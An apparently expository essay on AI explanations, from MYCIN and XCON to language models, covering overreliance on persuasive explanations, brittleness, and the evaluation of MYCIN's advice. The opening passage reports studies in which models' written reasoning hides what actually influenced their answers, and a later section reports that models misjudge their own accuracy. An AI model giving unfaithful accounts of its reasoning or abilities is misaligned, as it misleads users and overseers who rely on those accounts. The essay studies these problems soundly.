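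Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for a similar problem without planting hints. They asked models to compare two things, such as whether one river is longer than another, and later asked whether the second is longer than the first. Some models tended to answer yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that the models leaned towards yes or no before producing the argument. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

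Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did very well in one study and poorly in the other. The studies could detect different things, which helps explain the difference. Reversed questions reveal contradictions, but a model can avoid contradicting itself and still leave out something that influenced its answer. The hints tested for such omissions, though in an artificial setting where the model could often reach an answer without writing much down. When a model cannot do a long calculation without written steps, the text has to contain more of the real work. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may be different for the models of late 2026.

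A language model can explain what tetracycline does to a child's teeth and rephrase the explanation as often as the user likes, which is most of what Clancey, Swartout and Moore were trying to achieve. MYCIN was more dependable at showing what had affected its advice. In one session, a user asked whether it had considered that a patient was not a compromised host. The program searched its record and named two rules that had failed for that reason. A language model answers the same question by writing more text, which may be no more complete than its original reasoning.

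## Whether explanations led users to trust the right advice

The Stanford group thought it obvious that explanations would make physicians more willing to accept a program's advice. Even so, a user can ask for explanations and accept more advice because of them without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Appropriate reliance requires that ability, because it means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

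Suppose a program is right in eight cases out of ten. Without explanations, a physician accepts six of the eight right recommendations and one of the two wrong ones, making seven correct decisions. If explanations persuade the physician to accept everything, the physician makes eight correct decisions. Acceptance and results both improve, but the physician no longer catches any of the program's mistakes.

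### What physicians asked for

In August 1980, Stanford held a tutorial on medical computing. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, reported a survey of 146 physicians, 85 of whom had registered for it. The physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should do, on a scale from −2 to +2. Explanation came first:

| The program should... | Average rating |
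|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

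Physicians could rate error-free performance negatively and still care about accuracy, because the statements described perfection, which physicians do not expect of human colleagues either. It makes sense to tolerate errors and also want explanations, since users need a way to notice when the program is wrong.

The sample probably favoured people who were interested in such programs. It included the 85 who had signed up for the tutorial and 61 physicians from a comparison group of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians, a response rate of 41%. Teach and Shortliffe wrote that they could not generalise with certainty to the whole country, but had no reason to expect markedly different results from a national survey. The first statement is safer because physicians in private practice, who made up most of the profession, expected less benefit from these programs than academics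 did. However, the demand ratings varied little between groups, so explanation might well have ranked high in a broader sample too.

Nearly half the physicians had no experience with computers, so many were rating features they had never used. Half of the tutorial's participants completed the questionnaire again afterwards. Their average demand rating rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of the demands did not change.

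Teach and Shortliffe recommended that programs justify their advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms. They also concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. Their survey recorded what physicians wanted, but none of them had to accept or reject advice, so it could not establish how explanations would affect their decisions. A persuasive explanation also helps only when the advice is right.

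### How often people opened explanations

People who say they want explanations do not necessarily ask for them. Gilbert found that explanation was common throughout conversations between people, but that computer users seldom requested it, even in experiments where a hidden person played the computer. Users may not have expected a computer to explain itself well, or they may have stuck to commands because the situation was strange.

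Gilbert thought that people mostly want an explanation when advice surprises them, and that they ask the program for one only if they cannot account for the advice themselves. Dhaliwal's experiment in *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* (1993) partly supports this. Eighty novices and experts used a financial analysis program, and they opened the fewest explanations when they agreed with the program very strongly or hardly at all.

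Users who fully agree with advice or firmly reject it are unlikely to read the explanation, even though it might show them that the advice they accepted is wrong or the advice they rejected is right.

Dhaliwal also compared explanations given before the program's recommendation with those given after it. People used the later ones more, and using them more made their judgements more accurate but did not change how useful they thought the explanations were. Using the earlier ones more did not affect accuracy but went with higher ratings of usefulness. A designer who relied on users' ratings would therefore have kept the explanations that did not improve accuracy.

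Small differences in the effort needed to reach an explanation also mattered. Mao, in *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (1995), gave 26 professionals and 29 accounting students one of two programs for financial analysis. Both contained the same information, but one let users reach explanations through links in the text. People with the links asked for more explanations of the underlying subject and made more accurate decisions. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* reported an experiment comparing explanations that appeared automatically with optional ones, and concluded that even a single keystroke could affect whether someone viewed an explanation.

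The physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey ranked ease of use ninth out of 15. They may have underestimated how much a little effort would put them off, or they may have been more motivated than the people in these experiments.

In their 1999 review, *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat concluded that people would not use explanations that took too much effort to get. They recommended showing explanations automatically where this would not be too intrusive, and making them specific to the case. Today's language models usually do this by default, since they rarely answer without some supporting detail. Their users no longer have to ask for an explanation, so its effect on them matters more than the effort of getting it.

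### Explanations that made advice more convincing

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate conclusions from a simulated expert system. The system gave trace, justification (the underlying reasons) and strategy explanations, much the same three kinds as in Southwick's car example. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications did the most to change their minds.

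This result supports Clancey and Swartout's view that a trace alone was not enough. But Ye and Johnson measured changes in belief, and a change towards the program's conclusion is an improvement only if the conclusion is right. They expected the finding to apply in other fields where, as in auditing, decisions have serious consequences and are hard to check. A convincing argument for a wrong conclusion is especially dangerous in such fields.

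Justifications can also improve people's opinion of a program without improving the program itself. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* found that including justifications affected people's ratings of how easy the program was to use, although it did not change how easy the program actually was to use.

The length and tone of an explanation can affect how much users accept advice, even when the advice is the same. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, gave 116 business students 30 graphs, each with a forecast of the next value and a range it would probably fall in. All the students received the same forecasts, but the explanations were either short or long and sounded either confident or tentative. Students who read long or confident explanations made smaller changes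 to the suggested ranges.

People who undervalue good advice may do better if they are persuaded to take it. Gönül and colleagues cited earlier experiments in which students kept ignoring a program's good advice, even when they could see that it was outperforming them and they were being paid for accuracy. Greater acceptance could also explain why explanations improved accuracy in the studies by Dhaliwal and Mao. If the programs mostly gave sound advice, people could have made better decisions just by agreeing more often, without getting any better at spotting mistakes.

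### Advice that replaced a right diagnosis

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, counted changes in both directions. Their 216 participants, from three academic medical centres, were divided equally among faculty physicians, senior residents and final-year medical students. Each participant worked through nine difficult cases based on real patients. They listed possible diagnoses for each case on their own, then made a new list after using either QMR or a similar program called ILIAD.

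The correct diagnosis was on the list in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards. The gain was modest because participants added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases (12.0%) but dropped it in 117 (6.0%).

The losses look worse as a share of the 764 cases in which participants started with the right diagnosis. They lost it in 15% of those cases, and gained it in 20% of the roughly 1,170 cases where they started without it. Dropping the right diagnosis from a list is less serious than treating a patient for the wrong disease, but it could delay the right test.

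The experiment had no control group, so some participants may have changed their lists only because they were looking at the case again. It also tested whole consultations and did not compare people who received explanations with people who did not. Students benefited more than residents and faculty, and QMR users more than ILIAD users. QMR had a critique function, but users may not have used it or interpreted the result correctly.

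Wrong advice can have a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

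*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, reported a much smaller loss of accuracy. Wrong feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and students' by 9.6 points, while right feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points overall. These figures compare answers before and after the feedback, so participants had already committed to an opinion of their own. Dratsch and colleagues had also deliberately built up their readers' confidence in the system. Either difference might account for part of the gap, though the two studies also used different images and kinds of feedback.

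### Explanations from language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations on right and wrong answers separately. They prepared answers using ChatGPT and Perplexity and showed them to 308 people as answers from a fictional model called Theta. Each question, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, had two possible answers. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

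The first two columns of figures below give the share of Theta's answers that people accepted. The others give the share of questions people would get right at two levels of model accuracy, assuming that the rates at which they accept right answers and wrong answers don't change with the model's accuracy.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People correct if the model is right 50% of the time | People correct if the model is right 90% of the time |
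|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Because the increase was larger for right answers, people got slightly more questions right overall. With a model that was right 90% of the time, explanations would improve people's results by more than nine points, although people would catch fewer of the model's mistakes. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would consider the explanations a success, though someone who mainly wanted to avoid a rare but dangerous error might disagree.

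Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so people accepted more wrong answers than right ones even without explanations. This left less room for acceptance of wrong answers to rise, so the effect of explanations may look smaller than it would with other questions.

Without sources, participants rated Theta's justifications almost the same when the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) as when it was wrong (5.51). Explanations also made them less inclined to ask a follow-up question. For wrong answers, the share who said they were likely to ask one fell from 65% to 28%. Moore and Swartout's method depended on such questions. A fluent explanation may satisfy users before their questions have revealed what they need.

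People accepted about 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a visible contradiction, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. In one contradictory explanation, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. However, only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and those three questions may have differed in other ways.

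Sources were the only addition that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers while increasing acceptance of right ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not click. The links were real and mostly accurate, but most people who opened one for a wrong answer still accepted the answer. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

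### Errors that readers missed

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how well people notice flaws in a model's written reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, and its reasoning. Park and colleagues had introduced an error into some of the reasoning.

Participants reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction and 66% with an invented detail, but in only 39% of cases where the reasoning left out an important step. They also reported an error in 16% of cases where the reasoning was sound. The result for omissions is discouraging for anyone who hopes readers will notice what a model leaves out, since they have to work out for themselves what should have been there. They would probably find it even harder to notice an unmentioned influence, such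 as the hints in Anthropic's tests of written reasoning, because the text could be a complete argument without it.

Trust in the model correlated strongly with agreement with its verdict (0.82), and people who agreed were less likely to report an error. Those who agreed may have read less critically because they liked the conclusion, or those who disagreed may have done so because they had found a mistake. The correlation does not distinguish between these possibilities. The first would fit Dhaliwal's finding that people who strongly agreed with a program seldom opened its explanations.

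Confident wording made participants less likely to detect errors but had no measurable effect on their agreement or trust. This partly conflicts with what Gönül and colleagues found, which was that students accepted more of a forecast when the explanation was confident. The tasks may explain the difference. People often have their own view on a moral question before they read the model's answer, whereas a student looking at an unfamiliar graph has less reason to resist a suggested range.

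### Arguments for and against an answer

Explanations that give only reasons for an answer do little to help the reader reject it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared such explanations with several alternatives, including one that gave arguments on both sides. The participants were high school graduates, in five groups of 25. Each saw eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, of which the model, DeepSeek R1, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

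| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The arguments in favour had much the same effect as the explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In both studies, the researchers chose an answer and then had a model argue for it, and people accepted more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

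Palod and colleagues concluded that written reasoning, too, persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted far more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, but almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. The reasoning therefore helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, though it did not lead them to reject more of the wrong ones. This may be because a model's reasoning can include doubts and false starts, which an argument written afterwards to defend the answer would leave out.

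Users who saw arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers least often, but the evidence is weak. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and this group accepted about seven fewer than the group given no explanation. A larger experiment could easily find a smaller effect.

The participants' own opinions were again misleading. In 83% of cases, they said that arguments for the answer helped them understand how the model had reached it, even though another model had written those arguments afterwards. They said the same of the full reasoning in only 57% of cases. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted more of the answers than when they found it unhelpful (87% compared with 36%) but judged fewer correctly (56% compared with 67%).

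The models of late 2026 make fewer mistakes on questions like these than the older models in these experiments, but people would not necessarily be better at spotting the mistakes that remain. People have less reason to look for errors when they rarely see them, and a stronger model's errors may be harder to recognise.

A more accurate model would also change which explanation works best. When half the answers were wrong, people who saw the full reasoning and people who saw arguments on both sides each judged about 60% of answers correctly. If each group's rates of accepting right answers and wrong answers stayed the same with a model that was right 90% of the time, the full-reasoning group would judge about 72% correctly and the both-sides group about 66%. The both-sides group would still catch more of the model's errors, which might matter more than the overall score when checking a child's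 dose of medicine, but less when checking a pub quiz answer.

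## What happened when a case fell outside the rules

Users had the least help in spotting a mistake when the program's rules did not cover their case. Expert systems could fail sharply, often without warning, on cases only slightly outside those they were built for. Researchers call this brittleness. It followed from the way backward chaining chose questions, and the two-rule program for householders is small enough to show every step.

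### A fact with no parameter

That program concludes that the main breaker has tripped if the kitchen light and the fridge are dead but the neighbours have power. Suppose the householder's prepayment meter ran out of credit overnight and cut off the electricity.

1. The program starts with whether the breaker has tripped, so it needs to know whether the flat has power.
2. It asks about the light and the fridge. The householder answers truthfully that both are dead, and the program records that the flat has no power.
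3. It asks about the neighbours, whose lights are on.
4. Every condition now holds, and the program concludes that the breaker has tripped.

The breaker is fine. The householder may even be looking at a meter that shows zero credit, but the program has no parameter for credit and no rule that tests it. Because the program uses backward chaining, it requests only facts that some rule tests, so it never asks about credit.

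MYCIN's other features would not have exposed the error. The HOW command would have listed the findings that the light and fridge were dead and that the neighbours had power, all of which were true. A missing rule could not have lowered the conclusion's certainty factor either.

A missing value was easier to handle than a missing parameter. When a MYCIN user typed UNKNOWN for two measurements of kidney function, the program could add a warning about the dose because it had a parameter for each measurement. If the fact that made a case unusual had no parameter, the program's record of that case looked exactly like the record of a routine one.

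The Stanford group knew that its method suited only some problems. *Major Lessons from This Work* lists the conditions, including a "closed world" with a reasonably small vocabulary that covers the problem. MYCIN had the names of 120 organisms, and its rules linked evidence directly to 25 of them. It identified the others through tables or earlier cultures. It could not identify an organism that was not on the list, whatever the evidence.

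### McCarthy's cholera patient

The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy used MYCIN in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) to argue that expert systems lacked knowledge that almost everyone has. He called them "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually did not detect when they had reached their limits.

In the best-known example, someone tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera drains the body of fluid, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

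MYCIN was designed to choose drugs, and it had no way to represent what would happen to the patient afterwards. McCarthy's list of the kinds of things it could represent included bacteria, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the lecture, points out that a physician could not ask MYCIN what harm penicillin might do to a particular patient, or when that patient would be ready to go home.

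Cholera would have been difficult even for a program that made predictions. The AI systems McCarthy knew of represented an event by describing the new situation it produced, but in cholera the antibiotic is killing the bacteria at the same time as the damaged intestines are losing fluid. McCarthy thought that finding a convenient way to express what people know about such cases was a major unsolved problem.

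MYCIN did sometimes indicate that a case was outside its knowledge. If a user entered a bacterium it did not have, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it replied "unrecognized response". That was unhelpful, but it warned the physician. MYCIN gave no such warning for the cholera bacterium, because it had the name. A physician who had not thought of Legionnaires' disease would also have had no warning, because they would not have typed the name of its bacterium.

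McCarthy also told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, and the program accepted it. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but the builders had added it to avoid pointless questions, and nothing applied it to the site of a culture.

This illustrates McCarthy's general objection that a rule holds a fact only as part of a specific procedure. Someone who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain one. A programmer would have to foresee each of these uses and write rules for it.

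People also deal with exceptions through a convention that lets them leave out what is ordinary, provided they can report what is unusual. A MYCIN user could not volunteer an unusual fact, however important it was. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, McCarthy illustrates the convention with a customer who orders a birdcage. The builder should put a top on it without being told, because birds usually fly. If the bird is a penguin and the top would be a waste, the customer has to mention that.

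MYCIN was built to advise on blood infections and meningitis, so the cholera example is weak evidence about the quality of its advice. It is much better evidence that the program could advise on a case outside those areas without any sign that it was doing so.

### Common-sense knowledge and causal models

One proposed solution was to give programs the everyday knowledge they lacked. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to write that knowledge down in a formal language. A specialist program that ran out of rules could then fall back on general facts. Lenat illustrated the problem with a skin disease program that receives truthful answers about the reddish spots on a rusty old car and diagnoses measles. With Cyc's help, the program could have rejected the case because cars do not catch diseases.

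Work on Cyc continued for decades, and its staff collected millions of statements. The company Cycorp found some specialised customers for it, but Cyc never became the common foundation for other programs that Lenat had wanted. Someone had to think of each kind of fact before a program could use it, so a larger collection covered more cases but still left some out.

A second group of researchers wanted programs to reason about causes. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, explained why both main approaches to medical expert systems had disappointed them. Rules recorded what experts did without explaining why, and new rules often interfered with old ones in unexpected ways. INTERNIST-I and similar programs, which matched patients against stored disease profiles, struggled when a disease changed over time or when another disease or earlier treatment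 had altered its signs.

A causal program stored findings and bodily processes as points in a network, with links from causes to effects. It used them to build a model of the individual patient:

1. It formed a small set of hypotheses that were consistent with the findings. One program did this by looking for a chain of causes that connected all the important abnormalities.
2. It worked out what else should be true under each hypothesis.
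3. It looked for information that would separate the hypotheses, such as the level of sodium in the urine when a patient was passing too little of it.

Such a program could also detect that part of a case was unexplained. If a patient had lost some blood, but not enough to explain the severity of the anaemia, the program would look for another source of bleeding or consider a laboratory error. MYCIN added up the evidence for each conclusion but had no comparable step for finding what its conclusions left unexplained.

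A causal model might have helped with the cholera patient by linking damaged intestines to fluid loss and fluid loss to death. But the comparison between blood loss and anaemia works only because the program can represent both. In the household example, a tripped breaker fully explains the dead light and the dead fridge, so a causal program without the meter in its network would have found no unexplained symptoms.

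Speed was the more immediate obstacle, because exploring every case in detail took too long even on the fast computers of the time. Researchers therefore had programs try simple associations first and reason more deeply only when those failed. Schwartz and colleagues reported in 1987 that this work had produced new insights but no clinically useful programs. Rule-based systems had succeeded almost entirely outside medicine, in limited jobs such as finding faults in telephone lines, where an occasional miss was acceptable. Schwartz's group thought that a range of programs that greatly helped physicians might be ready by 2000, but probably not much sooner.

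### The physician as part of the system

MYCIN's designers also relied on users to know not to enter cases outside its rules. The consultation format, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, "assumes a cooperative and knowledgeable user". The designers tried to ensure that no user's slip could cause an unrecoverable error, but they knew of no safeguard against malice or ignorance. They noted that McCarthy had entered the amniotic fluid "maliciously".

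McCarthy partly agreed. The physician "is supposed to supply the common sense", he said, and would presumably know that a cholera patient's diarrhoea needed treatment. He said it was "not clear" whether MYCIN needed common sense too. Some experts had told him that MYCIN was not close to usable because it could not detect its own limits. He suspected that this view came partly from programmers' habit of thinking that their users are idiots.

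The defence works well for the two famous examples, since any physician would see what was wrong. When the problem was less obvious, the user had to know the program's limits to judge whether a case was in scope. A physician would not have learned from medical training that the rules linked evidence directly to only 25 organisms, or which findings had no parameter. In effect, the working system was the program plus a user who had this knowledge, and testing the program's advice on suitable cases did not test whether users could identify those cases.

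There are reasons to doubt that users would have supplied the other half. People consult an expert when their own knowledge runs short, which is also when they are least able to see that the advice does not fit. The Stanford group designed MYCIN largely for physicians outside universities, with whom it had no daily contact. One of the book's own authors, who had no medical training, set off errors like McCarthy's out of ignorance. Clinicians at QMR's tutorials had believed the program had functions it lacked.

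None of this shows how often physicians would have used MYCIN on cases outside its scope. The group had planned to test the program on hospital wards, where such mistakes might have been noticed, but never ran the test.

A member of McCarthy's audience proposed a stricter standard, that at least two of the program, the physician and the patient should have common sense for the patient to be safe. MYCIN had none, so if the physician's judgement lapsed, the patient would have had only their own to rely on.

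Whitley (1990), in *Embedding expert systems in semi-formal domains*, described PESYS, a framework that gave users linked documents and other tools for examining the limits of a program's knowledge. These tools would help someone who already suspected that a case did not fit, but the householder with the empty meter would first have needed a reason to use them.

### Programs that accept almost anything

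Today's language models have most of the everyday knowledge that McCarthy found missing. They can explain why a cholera patient needs fluids urgently and why a penguin's cage doesn't need a top. They learned this in training, without anyone writing the facts down one by one as Cyc's staff did.

SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning with many trick questions, long served as evidence that people still had an advantage over AI models. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and a version of Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The test's creators have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model. Nine people are too few for a precise comparison, but the large gap McCarthy described is gone.

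The householder can also mention the meter to a language model, and the answer will probably connect it to the problem. But a householder who does not mention the meter may get a fluent explanation of how to reset a breaker. The model has the information needed to generate a question about the meter, but it may not generate one.

Language models accept almost any input, so they rarely give a user the equivalent of "unrecognized response". MYCIN's users could inspect at least some of its limits by calling up a list of the answers it would recognise. Language models have no such list, and their failures do not follow a boundary that a person would expect.

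*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test by Google researchers, examines this unevenness with 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. In one question, the model looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those in front with no steam rising from them. In another, it gives the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

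The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and related versions. All five could get at least one correct answer in every group of related versions, so they had some ability to answer the questions but did not use it reliably.

Much of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes independently will get all four answers right only about 89% of the time. The error rate is also higher than it would be for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

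Kim, Gu and colleagues gave small or older language models many variants of school mathematics problems and found that the models failed on some variants systematically rather than at random. Researchers can map a systematic weakness more easily than a random one, but a user who meets it for the first time doesn't know to expect it.

*Humanity's First Exam* measured how consistently models were right, but not whether they gave any warning when they were wrong. Kim and Moon (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* They asked models that interpret images to predict, before answering any test questions, how well they would do on different kinds of visual task, such as counting objects or reading text.

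Twenty-six openly available models predicted their own accuracy on a set of tasks. For pairs of tasks, a model's predictions identified the one it was worse at only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while the average accuracy of other models identified it 94% of the time. The same tasks were therefore mostly hard for all the models, but the models could not predict which ones. Twenty-three of the 26 overestimated their accuracy, and on average the models predicted 84% and achieved 72%.

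Stronger models also made errors other than overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated its accuracy by 18 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% overall accuracy and scored 87%, but the task for which it predicted its lowest accuracy was one of its best. A user who followed that prediction would have gone elsewhere for a task the model did well.

The models were also poor at predicting a gradual decline in their own accuracy. When Kim and Moon increased the number of objects to count, 22 of 27 open models predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. All 27 underestimated how much their accuracy would fall. This is close to the old problem of a case slightly outside the rules, except that the user sees no rules and no clear limit to what the model can do.

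These results cover only visual tasks, and a model might judge itself more accurately on text. Even so, they suggest that McCarthy's complaint is now only partly right. His criticism that programs lack common sense was true of MYCIN but is largely out of date, though programs still often fail without giving any sign of it.

A language model has one source of information that MYCIN lacked, the probabilities it calculates for the words it chooses. Kim and Moon averaged these probabilities over only five questions of each kind, without telling the model whether its answers were right. On average, these figures tracked a model's particular weaknesses better than its predictions did. In 23 of the 26 open models, they revealed weaknesses that other models' probabilities did not show. The confidence a model stated in words after each answer revealed little about these weaknesses. Only two of the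 six proprietary models in the study made the probabilities available, so users of the other four would have had to rely on the model's statements about itself.

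## Why accurate programs went unused

In a careful test within its field, MYCIN prescribed about as well as the infectious disease specialists at Stanford. It never reached the wards, but its failures outside that field were not the reason. By the time the test results appeared in 1979, its developers had already stopped working on the program.

### A blind test on ten patients

An earlier test on blood infections had gone well, but it was not blind, and the specialists who judged it disagreed about the best treatment for each patient. For meningitis, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, hid the program among human prescribers:

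1. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten past patients from a county hospital. All were hard to diagnose, and they included at least one case each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis.
2. The researchers compiled a detailed summary of each case up to the start of treatment. They ran MYCIN using only the information in the summary.
3. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student wrote prescriptions from the same summaries. They could use any reference book and take as long as they liked.
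4. Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on treating meningitis, wrote their own prescription for each case and then judged ten others. These came from MYCIN, the eight people at Stanford and the physicians who had actually treated the patient. The judges did not know that one prescriber was a program.

The judges marked each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The table counts the first two as acceptable.

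| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
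| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it led the highest-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but it did not show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. With ten patients, the figures support at most the conclusion that MYCIN was about as good as a specialist.

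Much of the shortfall in MYCIN's winning score of 65% came from disagreement among the judges. For one patient, no prescription could have satisfied all eight. MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four judges had, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

The prescribers differed most on the case of tuberculous meningitis, which half of them failed to treat. One clue was that the patient had had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before going to hospital. Everyone had this fact in the summary, but it was easy to overlook, and MYCIN's rules checked it systematically. The physicians who had treated the ten patients also covered every treatable cause, but partly by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

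The test evaluated MYCIN's rules much better than its interview. The program got its facts from summaries that someone had already compiled, not from a physician at a terminal answering questions about a patient in their care. A physician in a hurry might have left out the week of headaches or answered a question carelessly. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not established whether practising physicians would accept the program or how it would affect patients.

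### Why the Stanford group shelved MYCIN

According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, one goal of the MYCIN group was a system that "could and would be used in hospitals and private practice". By 1978 the program was fully operational, and trying it with physicians would have taken relatively little extra work. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* says the group decided against a trial because it expected physicians to reject MYCIN for "mundane reasons".

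One reason the program went unused was that physicians did not feel a need for it. The hospital survey that inspired the project found a great deal of irrational prescribing, but most physicians seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, so the group doubted they would seek advice.

Getting advice from MYCIN would also have been a chore. A physician considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held, but the group lacked the resources to connect the machines. Even with a connection, the shared research computer that ran MYCIN could not have offered physicians a reliable service. When many people were using the computer, the program paused between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. For a session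 with 43 prompts, like the sample session, that is one prompt every 40 to 85 seconds.

The researchers also had their own reasons to stop developing MYCIN. Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, two physicians who had supplied much of its medical knowledge, were leaving Stanford. Funding for more rules was hard to get once the program was large and competent, and the researchers preferred to address weaknesses they had found in its design by building a new system. From late 1978 they kept MYCIN only for demonstrations and student projects. Within five years its advice was badly out of date, because a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections.

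This account comes from the people who made the decision, and it is a forecast, because physicians were never offered MYCIN for daily practice. Researchers who wanted to start something new also had a motive to see the obstacles as decisive. ONCOCIN, which they designed to avoid these obstacles, was used in a clinic, but it differed from MYCIN in too many other ways to show which obstacle mattered most.

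### XCON and the assembly plants

R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation called XCON, faced few of these difficulties. Digital let customers choose their own components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors checked each order and worked out how to assemble the system. Polit recalled in *R1 And Beyond* that this work had become a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate it had failed. Digital's managers therefore knew they had a problem before anyone offered them an expert system.

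In the autumn of 1979, six experts checked the program's work on the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. McDermott reported 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out.

Digital then fitted XCON into its existing process. The program worked from the customer's purchase order, which the company needed anyway. The technical editor for that line of computers became the program's supervisor and checked its diagrams, and technicians built the machines from the correct ones.

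In daily use, XCON was much less accurate than the test had suggested. Between May and December 1980, its supervisors sent in problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes were spread fairly evenly over five categories:

- a wrong description of a component
- a wrong rule
- a missing rule
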